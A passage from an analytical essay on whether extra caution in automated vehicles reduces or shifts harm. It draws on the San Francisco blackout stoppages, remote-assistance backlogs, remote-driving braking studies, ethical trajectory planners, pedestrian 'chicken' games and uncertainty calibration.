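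The rates also leave out some of the crashes that needless braking is most likely to cause. Teoh and colleagues put any crash involving a motorcyclist or cyclist in a separate category, even if the rider ran into the back of the car, so the two motorcycle crashes that led to the Zoox investigation would not have counted as rear-end crashes. Waymo shows no sign of a similar problem. It had 8 motorcycle crashes with injuries by June 2026, compared with about 43 expected for human drivers, though its figures don't show how many of the 8 were from behind.

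Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it brakes for nothing and the driver behind swerves into somebody else. This is fair, because police data leave out human drivers in the same position, but neither rate includes this part of the harm from sudden braking.

The benefits of caution may well make up for some crashes from behind. Waymo's biggest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. If cautious driving accounts for even a fifth of that reduction of 389, it prevented about as many injury crashes as the roughly 79 in which someone hit a Waymo from behind. Caution can't have caused all 79, because human drivers would have had a similar number.

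We don't know how much of the reduction at intersections comes from caution, because software that never gets drunk or runs a red light would avoid many of these crashes without being especially cautious. In Jang's data, when two vehicles going straight on crossing roads collided, the automated car was stationary in 20% of cases, against 0.4% for human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of the automated cars had probably stopped to avoid a driver who was making a mistake, but others may have stopped in the other driver's way.

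## Is stopping and waiting a safe fallback?

An automated car that is too unsure to continue usually falls back on stopping, which engineers call a minimal-risk stop, even though a stationary car can obstruct others. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a car should reach when it can't finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, writes that he has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard in this definition. He doubts that a car belongs at level 4, the level for cars that don't rely on a human driver to take over, if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

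### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a car at a junction can either go or ask a remote worker whether it is safe to go. If it goes without asking, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision that the worker would have prevented, and a collision causes 100 units of harm. Asking therefore prevents 0.01 units of harm on average. But waiting for an answer also causes harm. The table uses invented rates to show how long the car can wait before that harm exceeds 0.01 units.

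| Where the car waits | Harm per minute | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at the kerb | 0.0001 | 100 minutes |
| In a traffic lane | 0.002 | 5 minutes |
| In front of an ambulance | 0.1 | 6 seconds |

In a traffic lane, a 10-second wait causes about 0.0003 units of harm, so asking is well worth it. A 40-minute wait causes 0.08 units, eight times the harm that asking prevents.

These rates are for a single stopped car. Drivers can usually get around one, but several at the same junction can block it, and the harm per minute then rises faster than the number of cars. A minimal-risk stop is therefore safe only if the car stops somewhere harmless, the wait is short and few other cars stop at the same time.

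### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The table combines accounts that Waymo (2026) and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The transportation agency also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

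| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights went dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out, met a stationary Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late |
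| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher called Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about automated cars peaked |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo's filing adds that 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage, meaning the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. The Authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that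 is the number of stops, or about two per car.

Waymo's figure includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, so some of those stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed at least three-quarters of the dark signals without such a stop. But 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours, and the real total is higher. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had blocked traffic.

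The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. That day, 911 received about 40% more calls than usual.

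Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state commission in January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four incidents. The city thinks many more went unrecorded because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Neither account reports whether the ambulance's delay harmed the patient, so the total harm is unknown.

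### When the whole fleet asks at once

Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They can easily keep up with 5 requests a minute, but if 15 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 5 cars a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. The last column of the table shows how long the backlog then takes to clear if requests drop back to 5 a minute.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the backlog |
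|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost none | Seconds | – |
| 12 | 120 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 20 | 600 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

If 15 requests arrive each minute, after 10 minutes a new request will wait 5 minutes for an answer. From then on, a car stopped in a traffic lane, as in the earlier example, would do less harm by driving on without an answer. The backlog also outlasts the surge, which may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Another is that the cars still had to get through the dark junctions to park or return to their depots.

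In practice the backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It would reach about 180 after an hour in a fleet of 829 cars. Nobody outside Waymo can do the calculation with real figures, because the company also declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

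The check looks safe on an ordinary day because the cars become unsure for unrelated reasons. One meets a badly parked lorry and another meets a broken traffic light. If 5 requests arrive per minute on average, an hour brings about 300, with a standard deviation of about 17. An hour with 900 would be almost 35 standard deviations above the average, so coincidence will almost certainly never produce one. A blackout can, because it makes all the cars unsure for the same reason. Testing one car at a time can't reveal the problem, since a single car always finds the staff free.

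Waymo introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars, and it reports that they worked during smaller outages. A fleet a tenth the size would have sent 1.5 requests a minute during the surge instead of 15. The checks became dangerous as the fleet grew, although the individual cars had not changed.

The backlog also depends on how readily the cars ask for help. If a fleet crosses 100 dark signals a minute and asks for help at 5% of them, the staff in this example can keep up. If a designer inflates the cars' uncertainty so that they ask at 15%, the 300-car backlog builds up.

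Stopped cars can also make the queue of requests harder to clear. Smith points out that some of Waymo's robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could waste time on a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting.

Callers to Waymo's hotline also had to wait in a queue during the December blackout, and city dispatchers had had trouble with the line before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, they called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Each car must also have a device that lets nearby officials speak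 to a remote worker. Waymo already had a phone line in December, so the rule will help in the next blackout only if enough people are available to answer calls.

### What a dark signal means in a blackout

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as without power. Its director of product management said at the March hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

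This could be better calibration rather than less caution. Waymo hasn't explained exactly why its cars asked for confirmation, but one sensible reason would be that a signal that looks dark may be showing red. Suppose the cameras fail to detect a lit signal 1 time in 100,000, and on an ordinary day 1 signal in 10,000 has really failed. There is then about a 9% chance that a signal that looks dark is lit, which is a good reason to ask. In a blackout where half the signals have failed, the same camera error rate makes that chance only about 1 in 100,000. A car that still assumed 9% during the blackout would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 9,000.

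The new system depends on somebody marking the right area. If the marked area includes streets that still have power, a car there may too readily accept a reading that a signal is dark. The system also covers only power failures, so another event that makes every car uncertain could still overwhelm the staff.

### The Cruise immobilizations

The best evidence that stopping can be safe comes from NHTSA's investigation of hard braking and immobilization in Cruise's cars. NHTSA found that none of the immobilizations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how easily others could detect it, which the automatic hazard lights helped them do.

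Where a car stops matters partly because other drivers need more distance to stop at higher speeds. A driver who needs 120 metres to stop at freeway speed needs only about 34 metres on a city street at 13 metres per second. Most drivers have plenty of warning of a car stopped with its hazard lights flashing on a straight city street, but they may not if the car is just past a bend on a fast road.

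NHTSA found no crashes or injuries in the immobilizations it reviewed, but it didn't publish how many it had reviewed. No crashes in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. NHTSA also states in its summary that immobilized cars can increase the risk of a crash. Its finding provides little information about delay, which was the main problem in San Francisco.

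### When a remote driver loses the connection

A Waymo car can still drive if it loses contact with the remote staff, because they only advise it. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car, which may have no software capable of driving. If the connection fails, nobody is in control. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) report that designers often make the car brake to a standstill immediately, and they question whether that is safe for the driver behind.

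They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. In each scene, a car or van was clearly following another vehicle. They simulated the vehicle in front losing its connection and braking until it stopped. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and then braked at 3.41 metres per second squared, which is fairly firm but well short of an emergency stop. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

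| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

A second model of the driver behind, based on a standard car-following formula, gave even higher rates. With a 2-second reaction time, they were 73% and 35%.

Both vehicles brake equally hard in the middle column, so that column mostly measures how closely drivers follow. In about half of the scenes, the driver behind was probably less than 2 seconds away.

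These percentages apply only when another driver is following and the connection has already failed. Brettin and colleagues don't estimate how often that happens, so the percentages aren't crash rates for remotely driven cars. Many scenes are also successive frames of the same two vehicles, so 186,000 overstates the independent evidence. Drivers might also brake harder than the simulation assumes, but when both vehicles braked at 6.5 metres per second squared, the collision rate for a 1-second reaction time under the car-following formula was still 10%, slightly above the 9% for ordinary braking.

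Gentler braking again has the drawback of a longer stop. From 50 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 3.41 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. At half that rate, it takes 56 metres and about 8 seconds, with nobody steering or looking for pedestrians.

Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to deal with this. The remote driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the driver has to keep that path clear. A long corridor allows gentle braking but forces the driver to go slowly, and it may be impossible to keep clear on a street with parked cars. A short corridor requires hard braking, which brings back the risk of being hit from behind. Whatever the corridor's length, someone could step into it after the connection fails.

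Germany's rules for remote driving require a minimal-risk manoeuvre that is separate from automatic emergency braking. Brettin and colleagues note that the rules don't specify what the manoeuvre must be able to do. In Britain, the Law Commission has warned that a vehicle stopping in its lane might be hit from behind, and leaves developers to show that their systems are safe enough.

### Stoppages in 2026

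The largest stoppage of 2026 involved Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at 8:57 pm on 31 March (Caixin Global, 2026, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

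Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. A Korean account, *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), mentions reports that other vehicles hit stopped cars from behind and that some emergency-call functions didn't work. If the collision reports are right, NHTSA's reassuring finding about Cruise doesn't apply to cars that stop on fast roads.

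The cause is still unclear. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that a communication or software fault triggered a "safe stop" mechanism whose designers may not have allowed for many cars stopping at once. By early September, Baidu had not published an explanation, although it had resumed limited service in outlying districts (FintecDaily, 2026, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*). In San Francisco, most of the cars could have driven on if somebody had answered their requests. If the Wuhan cars had lost the ability to drive safely, stopping may have been their only option, and better calibration wouldn't have helped, though a backup system that could move them to the roadside might have.

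On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so caution probably wasn't the main cause. But a car that could have driven on after ten minutes may run out of charge after several hours and block the road until a truck tows it.

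In March, a single Waymo car blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooting, Gioino reports. In November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, in places up to three feet deep, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A car should not drive into deep water, but stopping at the edge can block the lane for everyone behind it. Turning round or pulling into a side street would usually be safer, if the software can recognize the flood early enough.

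## Does caution move risk onto other people?

A robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic light may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance that someone else needs. Extra caution can reduce total harm, but it can also shift harm to other people without changing the total, or increase the total while improving the machine's own safety record. A car's position in its lane can have any of these effects.

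### Between a parked car and a cyclist

Suppose an automated car is driving between parked cars on its right and a cyclist on its left, with 2 metres of spare width to divide between the two sides. It might hit somebody unloading a parked car, or the cyclist might swerve into it. Suppose also that every extra 20 centimetres on one side halves the expected harm there and doubles it on the other.

| Gap to parked cars | Gap to cyclist | Harm to people at parked cars | Harm to cyclist | Total harm |
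|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 1.4 m | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 2 | 16 | 18 |

Widening the gap to the parked cars from 0.6 to 0.8 metres reduces total harm from 18 units to 12. Widening it to 1 metre leaves the total at 12 but shifts 4 units onto the cyclist. At 1.2 metres the total returns to 18, and the cyclist bears most of it.

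A score that counts only at-fault crashes would include hitting a person beside a parked car, but probably not a crash in which a cyclist swerved into the car's side. Each move to the left would therefore improve the car's score, even when total harm is rising. A score that counts only injuries to the car's own passengers would probably miss both collisions, because neither is likely to hurt them. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the industry describes itself as usually blameless for crashes. That description could be true even of a company whose cars all passed within 80 centimetres of cyclists.

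A planner that counts the risk to both people can still go wrong if its designer inflates only one of the risks. If the designer doubles the estimated harm at the parked cars, the 1-metre gap has the lowest computed total. The true total is still 12, so the inflation has only moved risk onto the cyclist. Multiplying the estimate by eight makes the planner choose 1.2 metres, which raises the true total to 18. Inflating both risks equally would not move the car. Slowing down would reduce both risks, but would cause a short delay and some danger from traffic behind.

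### Planners that weigh everyone's risk

To avoid this, a planner has to estimate the risk to each person separately. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define it as

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For two road users A and B, the change for A is

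change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

If a car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the car weighs 1,500 kilograms while the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A planner that counts only its own passengers' risk will therefore give almost no weight to hitting a cyclist.

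The planner generates many possible paths and rejects those above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. For example, it might stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress. The risk part of the score combines four principles:

| Principle | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Least total risk | Penalizes the average risk across all road users |
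| Equal treatment | Penalizes differences in risk between road users |
| Protecting the worst off | Penalizes the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger |

These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the passengers a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 4, while another gives each of them 3. The first path has the lower total risk, but the second splits the risk equally. Using the equality principle alone would even mean choosing a path that gave each of them 5 over the first path, though it is worse for both. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore combine the principles, but they leave society to decide the weights.

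Protecting the worst off ignores probability, as worst-case planning does. If a designer added phantom pedestrians to the model, each would affect this part of the score as much as a real person in the same place.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the automated car's risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner gave much lower risks to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The car's own risk was similar under both planners. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated crashes was also about the same under both. There were too few crashes to show that the planner failed, but the result means that most of the evidence in its favour comes from its own risk estimates.

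Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. When the car passes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict exactly where both vehicles are going, but the other driver can't. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

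Three versions of the planner were tested in 683 scenarios. One minimized only the car's risk, one minimized only other people's, and one minimized the average of the two. Compared with minimizing only the car's risk, minimizing the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimizing only other people's risk led to the highest overall risk because it put so much on the car. A planner can therefore fail by counting only the risk to other people as well as by counting only the risk to its own passengers.

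The comparison favours the balanced planner because Tolksdorf and colleagues judged all three planners by the quantity the balanced one was designed to minimize. They also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low and waited for a wider one when it was higher. Inflating that uncertainty would presumably make the car wait more often, whether or not the other drivers were really unsure.

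### Is lower total harm enough?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that an automated car can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. They quote an example from Goodall of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that others can travel more safely. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

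An absolute rule would reject the car, and 900 more people would die. Many of the people who die in cars are pedestrians at other times, so the two groups overlap. The objection to the car is much stronger if a design change could protect the pedestrians cheaply. Koopman and Widen make this point about any recognizable pattern of crashes, and expect the public to object to a pattern that a company could have fixed, even if its cars are safer overall.

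Fairness can also decide between options with equal total harm, such as gaps of 0.8 and 1 metre to the parked cars in the lane example. The European report also suggests that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities in risk. If cyclists already face more danger on that street than people unloading cars, this is a reason to choose 0.8 metres and leave the cyclist more room.

### What if pedestrians know the car will stop?

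In practice, other road users learn how cautious a car is and change their behaviour, which the discussion so far has left out. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. Even when pedestrians have the right of way, they usually yield to human drivers, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car that always obeys the law and avoids collisions removes that threat, so a pedestrian can step out and force it to stop.

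*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a blog post by an economics writer, gives numerical payoffs for such a game, with the pedestrian's payoff first in each cell.

| | Car goes | Car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian stays | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the car is certain to stay, the pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by staying, so the pedestrian always goes. If the car goes with probability *q*, going is worthwhile for the pedestrian only when

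−5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > *q*

which means that *q* must be below one-third. That is far too bold for real life because −5 is much too mild a payoff for being hit by a car. If it were −10,000, the pedestrian would go only if the chance that the car kept going was below about 1 in 3,300. A very small chance of a distracted driver is therefore enough to keep most people on the pavement.

A car that always yields to pedestrians could wait a very long time at a crossing. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and the car needs 8 seconds without a new one to get through. If one arrives every 5 seconds on average, the car waits about 12 seconds. With one every 2 seconds, it waits over a minute and a half, and with one every second, about 50 minutes. This is the freezing robot problem again, but here the car's caution also adds to the crowd, because people who would have waited for a human driver now step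 out.

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) conclude in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* that if a car and a pedestrian can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategy for each includes a small probability of letting a collision happen. In a simple version, suppose yielding loses one second and a collision is as bad as losing *U* seconds. If one side expects the other to keep going with probability *p*, it loses an average of *p* × *U* seconds by going and one second by yielding. These losses are equal when *p* is 1 ÷ *U*. If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, each side needs to keep going only once in a million encounters to make the other's losses equal, and both keep going once in a trillion.

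Few people would accept a car designed to run even that risk. The calculation also assumes that both players know the odds and respond to them exactly. Fox and colleagues suggest looking for other signals that would make a collision less likely. A later version of the theory replaces collisions with smaller penalties, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

Millard-Ball doesn't think it would necessarily be bad if pedestrians won the game. City centres might become better places to walk, with cars dropping people off at the edges. Cities might instead put up fences and fine jaywalkers, which would move the burden of the cars' caution onto pedestrians. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people go back to driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. That would be the worst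 result for safety if the automated cars were the better drivers.

### Do people actually take advantage?

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the first test of the game with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. It travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and Soni and Fox told the pedestrians to put one foot on every floor tile to slow them down too. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle's software chose randomly between full and half speed, using probabilities from the game. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

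In 57% of the recorded moments of conflict, the pedestrian crossed first. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the model fitted best if they treated a collision as equivalent to losing only 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's software used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians were mostly avoiding an uncomfortably close pass. At that speed, they also had little reason to fear injury.

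The three emergency stops are more revealing than the averages. Each pedestrian involved said they had deliberately tested the person with the power switch and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three cases are very few, but they are direct evidence that people took more risk because they trusted a machine to stop. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much progress the game-playing software gained.

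Other evidence is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones and thought it less risky. Their answers may differ from what they would do at a kerb. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) found that real drivers and pedestrians don't behave as conventional game theory predicts, so the exact probabilities in these models deserve little trust.

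*Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) analysed virtual-reality crossings by 249 people in Newcastle, England, and 109 in Toronto. It grouped one-minute sessions by how close in time the pedestrian and a vehicle came to colliding. The table gives the share of sessions in the two riskiest groups, using the measure that also captures near misses.

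| City | Automated vehicles only | Human-driven vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | 43% | 28% |
| Toronto | 23% | 22% |

The Newcastle result is consistent with people taking more chances with automated cars, but people may also have misread what the cars were about to do. The Toronto result suggests that neither happens everywhere. Nobody can be injured in virtual reality, which probably makes people bolder with both kinds of vehicle.

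If pedestrians do learn to step out in front of automated cars, the danger is greatest while those cars share the road with human-driven ones. Someone used to robotaxis stopping may step out in front of a driver who is looking at a phone.

Waymo's cars no longer seem to yield to everybody. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that they used to wait politely at stop signs but now drive more assertively and wait less for pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a test in which the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that didn't stop as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross.

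Assertive driving may keep traffic moving, but it shifts some of the waiting, and possibly some of the risk, back onto people who have the right of way. Assertiveness that helps at a stop sign, where another driver can also brake, is harder to justify at a crosswalk. The software would need to be very good at telling a hesitant pedestrian from one who isn't going to cross, and a cautious pedestrian is likely to look as if they aren't going to cross.

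### Drivers who switch the system off

People inside a car adapt too. If a safety system gives too many false alarms, the driver may switch it off and lose its protection against real hazards.

In 2017, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on cars that owners brought to dealerships for servicing. Front crash prevention, which warns of a collision or brakes to avoid it, was switched on in 93% of the cars that had it. Systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, or steer them back, were on in only 51%. Lane warnings can go off whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, even on an empty road, so annoyance is a likely reason for the difference. But the figures don't show how many of the alarms were false or how many crashes the switched-off systems would have prevented.

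Suppose one version of an emergency brake would prevent 45 of every 100 crashes, and a more sensitive version would prevent 50 but give more false alarms. If everyone keeps the first version on but more than 10% of drivers switch off the sensitive one, the sensitive one prevents fewer crashes. If only 51% keep it on, it prevents about 26. The sensitive version would still do better in the designer's tests, because those tests use cars with the brake switched on.

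A driver who switches off a needlessly sensitive automatic brake may also protect the driver behind. Keeping the brake and removing its false alarms would be ideal, but most owners can only choose from the manufacturer's settings.

### Trips left to human drivers

Someone who can't use an automated car usually travels some other way, often with a human driver. Keeping the car off the road until it is almost perfect therefore gives its maker a clean safety record but leaves other people exposed to the risks of ordinary human driving.

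*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND research organization. In one scenario, Americans could buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars were 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improved to 90% safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators kept the cars off the market until they were nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

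The dates are now outdated, but the argument depends more on the assumptions that cars improve faster when they drive more on public roads and that they are safer than human drivers at the start. Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone could have confirmed a small advantage in time. They put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have three to four deaths over 271 million miles, the driverless distance Waymo had reached by June 2026. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 28 billion miles, about 100 times as many.

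Another objection is that if the first cars turned out to be worse than human drivers, today's road users would bear extra risk for the safety of future ones without having agreed to it. Koopman and Widen add that some of the benefit might come from better brakes, which human drivers could have too. Kalra herself warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, and concluded that the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that this had not influenced the work.

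The case for waiting is weaker once a fleet has a good record. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute's study by Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

Now suppose that extra caution would cut the 19 to 18 but make trips slower. If *x* is the share of travel that riders switch to human drivers, the new total is

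18 × (1 − *x*) + 100*x*

This exceeds 19 once *x* is above about 1.2%. If more than about 1 in 80 trips went to human drivers, the extra caution would do more harm than good, even though Waymo's own crash rate had improved. The study left out freeways, so the ratio can't be used to judge whether California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips does more good than harm. The ratio also applies only if human drivers would otherwise make the same trips. If a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi may add risk to the road.

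Citywide figures don't yet show a benefit. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. The article calls the increase in injuries 2.6%, but on those numbers it is 0.4%. Changes this small could easily be chance, and Waymo's cars probably do too little of the city's driving to visibly affect the total. The figures are a fair reason to doubt claims that robotaxis have already made the city's streets safer, but they can't show how many people would have been hurt if human drivers had made Waymo's trips.

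## How can designers find the right amount of caution?

Extra caution can reduce total harm up to a point and increase it beyond that. The invented braking example shows how this can happen when a designer inflates every estimate by the same factor.

Suppose a car meets 10,000 possible hazards. As before, a collision causes 100 units of harm, braking prevents the collision but causes 0.5 units, and the car brakes if its estimate of the collision probability is above 0.005. For 9,000 of the hazards, the model correctly estimates the probability as 0.001. For the other 1,000, the true probability is 0.01, but the model estimates it as 0.002.

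| Inflation factor | Harm in the 9,000 correctly judged encounters | Harm in the 1,000 misjudged encounters | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 900 (drives on) | 1,000 (drives on) | 1,900 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 900 (drives on) | 500 (brakes) | 1,400 |
| Above 5 | 4,500 (brakes) | 500 (brakes) | 5,000 |

An inflation factor between 2.5 and 5 prevents 500 units of harm, while one slightly above 5 adds 3,100. A designer who knows that a factor is at least 2.5 would have to be more than 86% sure that it was below 5 for inflation to be worthwhile.

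Correcting only the 1,000 misjudged estimates also reduces the total to 1,400, without the danger of choosing too large a factor. It also works in cases where inflating every estimate doesn't. If the model had estimated 0.0005 for the misjudged encounters, any factor large enough to make the car brake for them would also make it brake for the other 9,000. No factor would then bring the total below 1,900, but correcting the estimates would still reduce it to 1,400.

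### Checking estimates against what happened

To correct the right estimates, a designer has to find out which ones are wrong. For positions, a common check is the normalized squared error. In one dimension this is

(error ÷ stated standard deviation)²

The squared error divided by the stated variance averages 1 if the stated uncertainty matches the errors. For a position on a map, the calculation uses the whole covariance matrix and the average should be 2. If the average is 8 instead, the errors are typically twice as large as stated, so the designer can multiply the covariance by 4. Conformal margins make a similar correction without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

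The average can hide errors that cancel out. If a car spends equal time in tunnels and on open roads, and scores 3 in tunnels and 1 on open roads, its average is a perfect 2 even though it is overconfident in tunnels and underconfident on open roads. The designer therefore needs to check each kind of situation separately.

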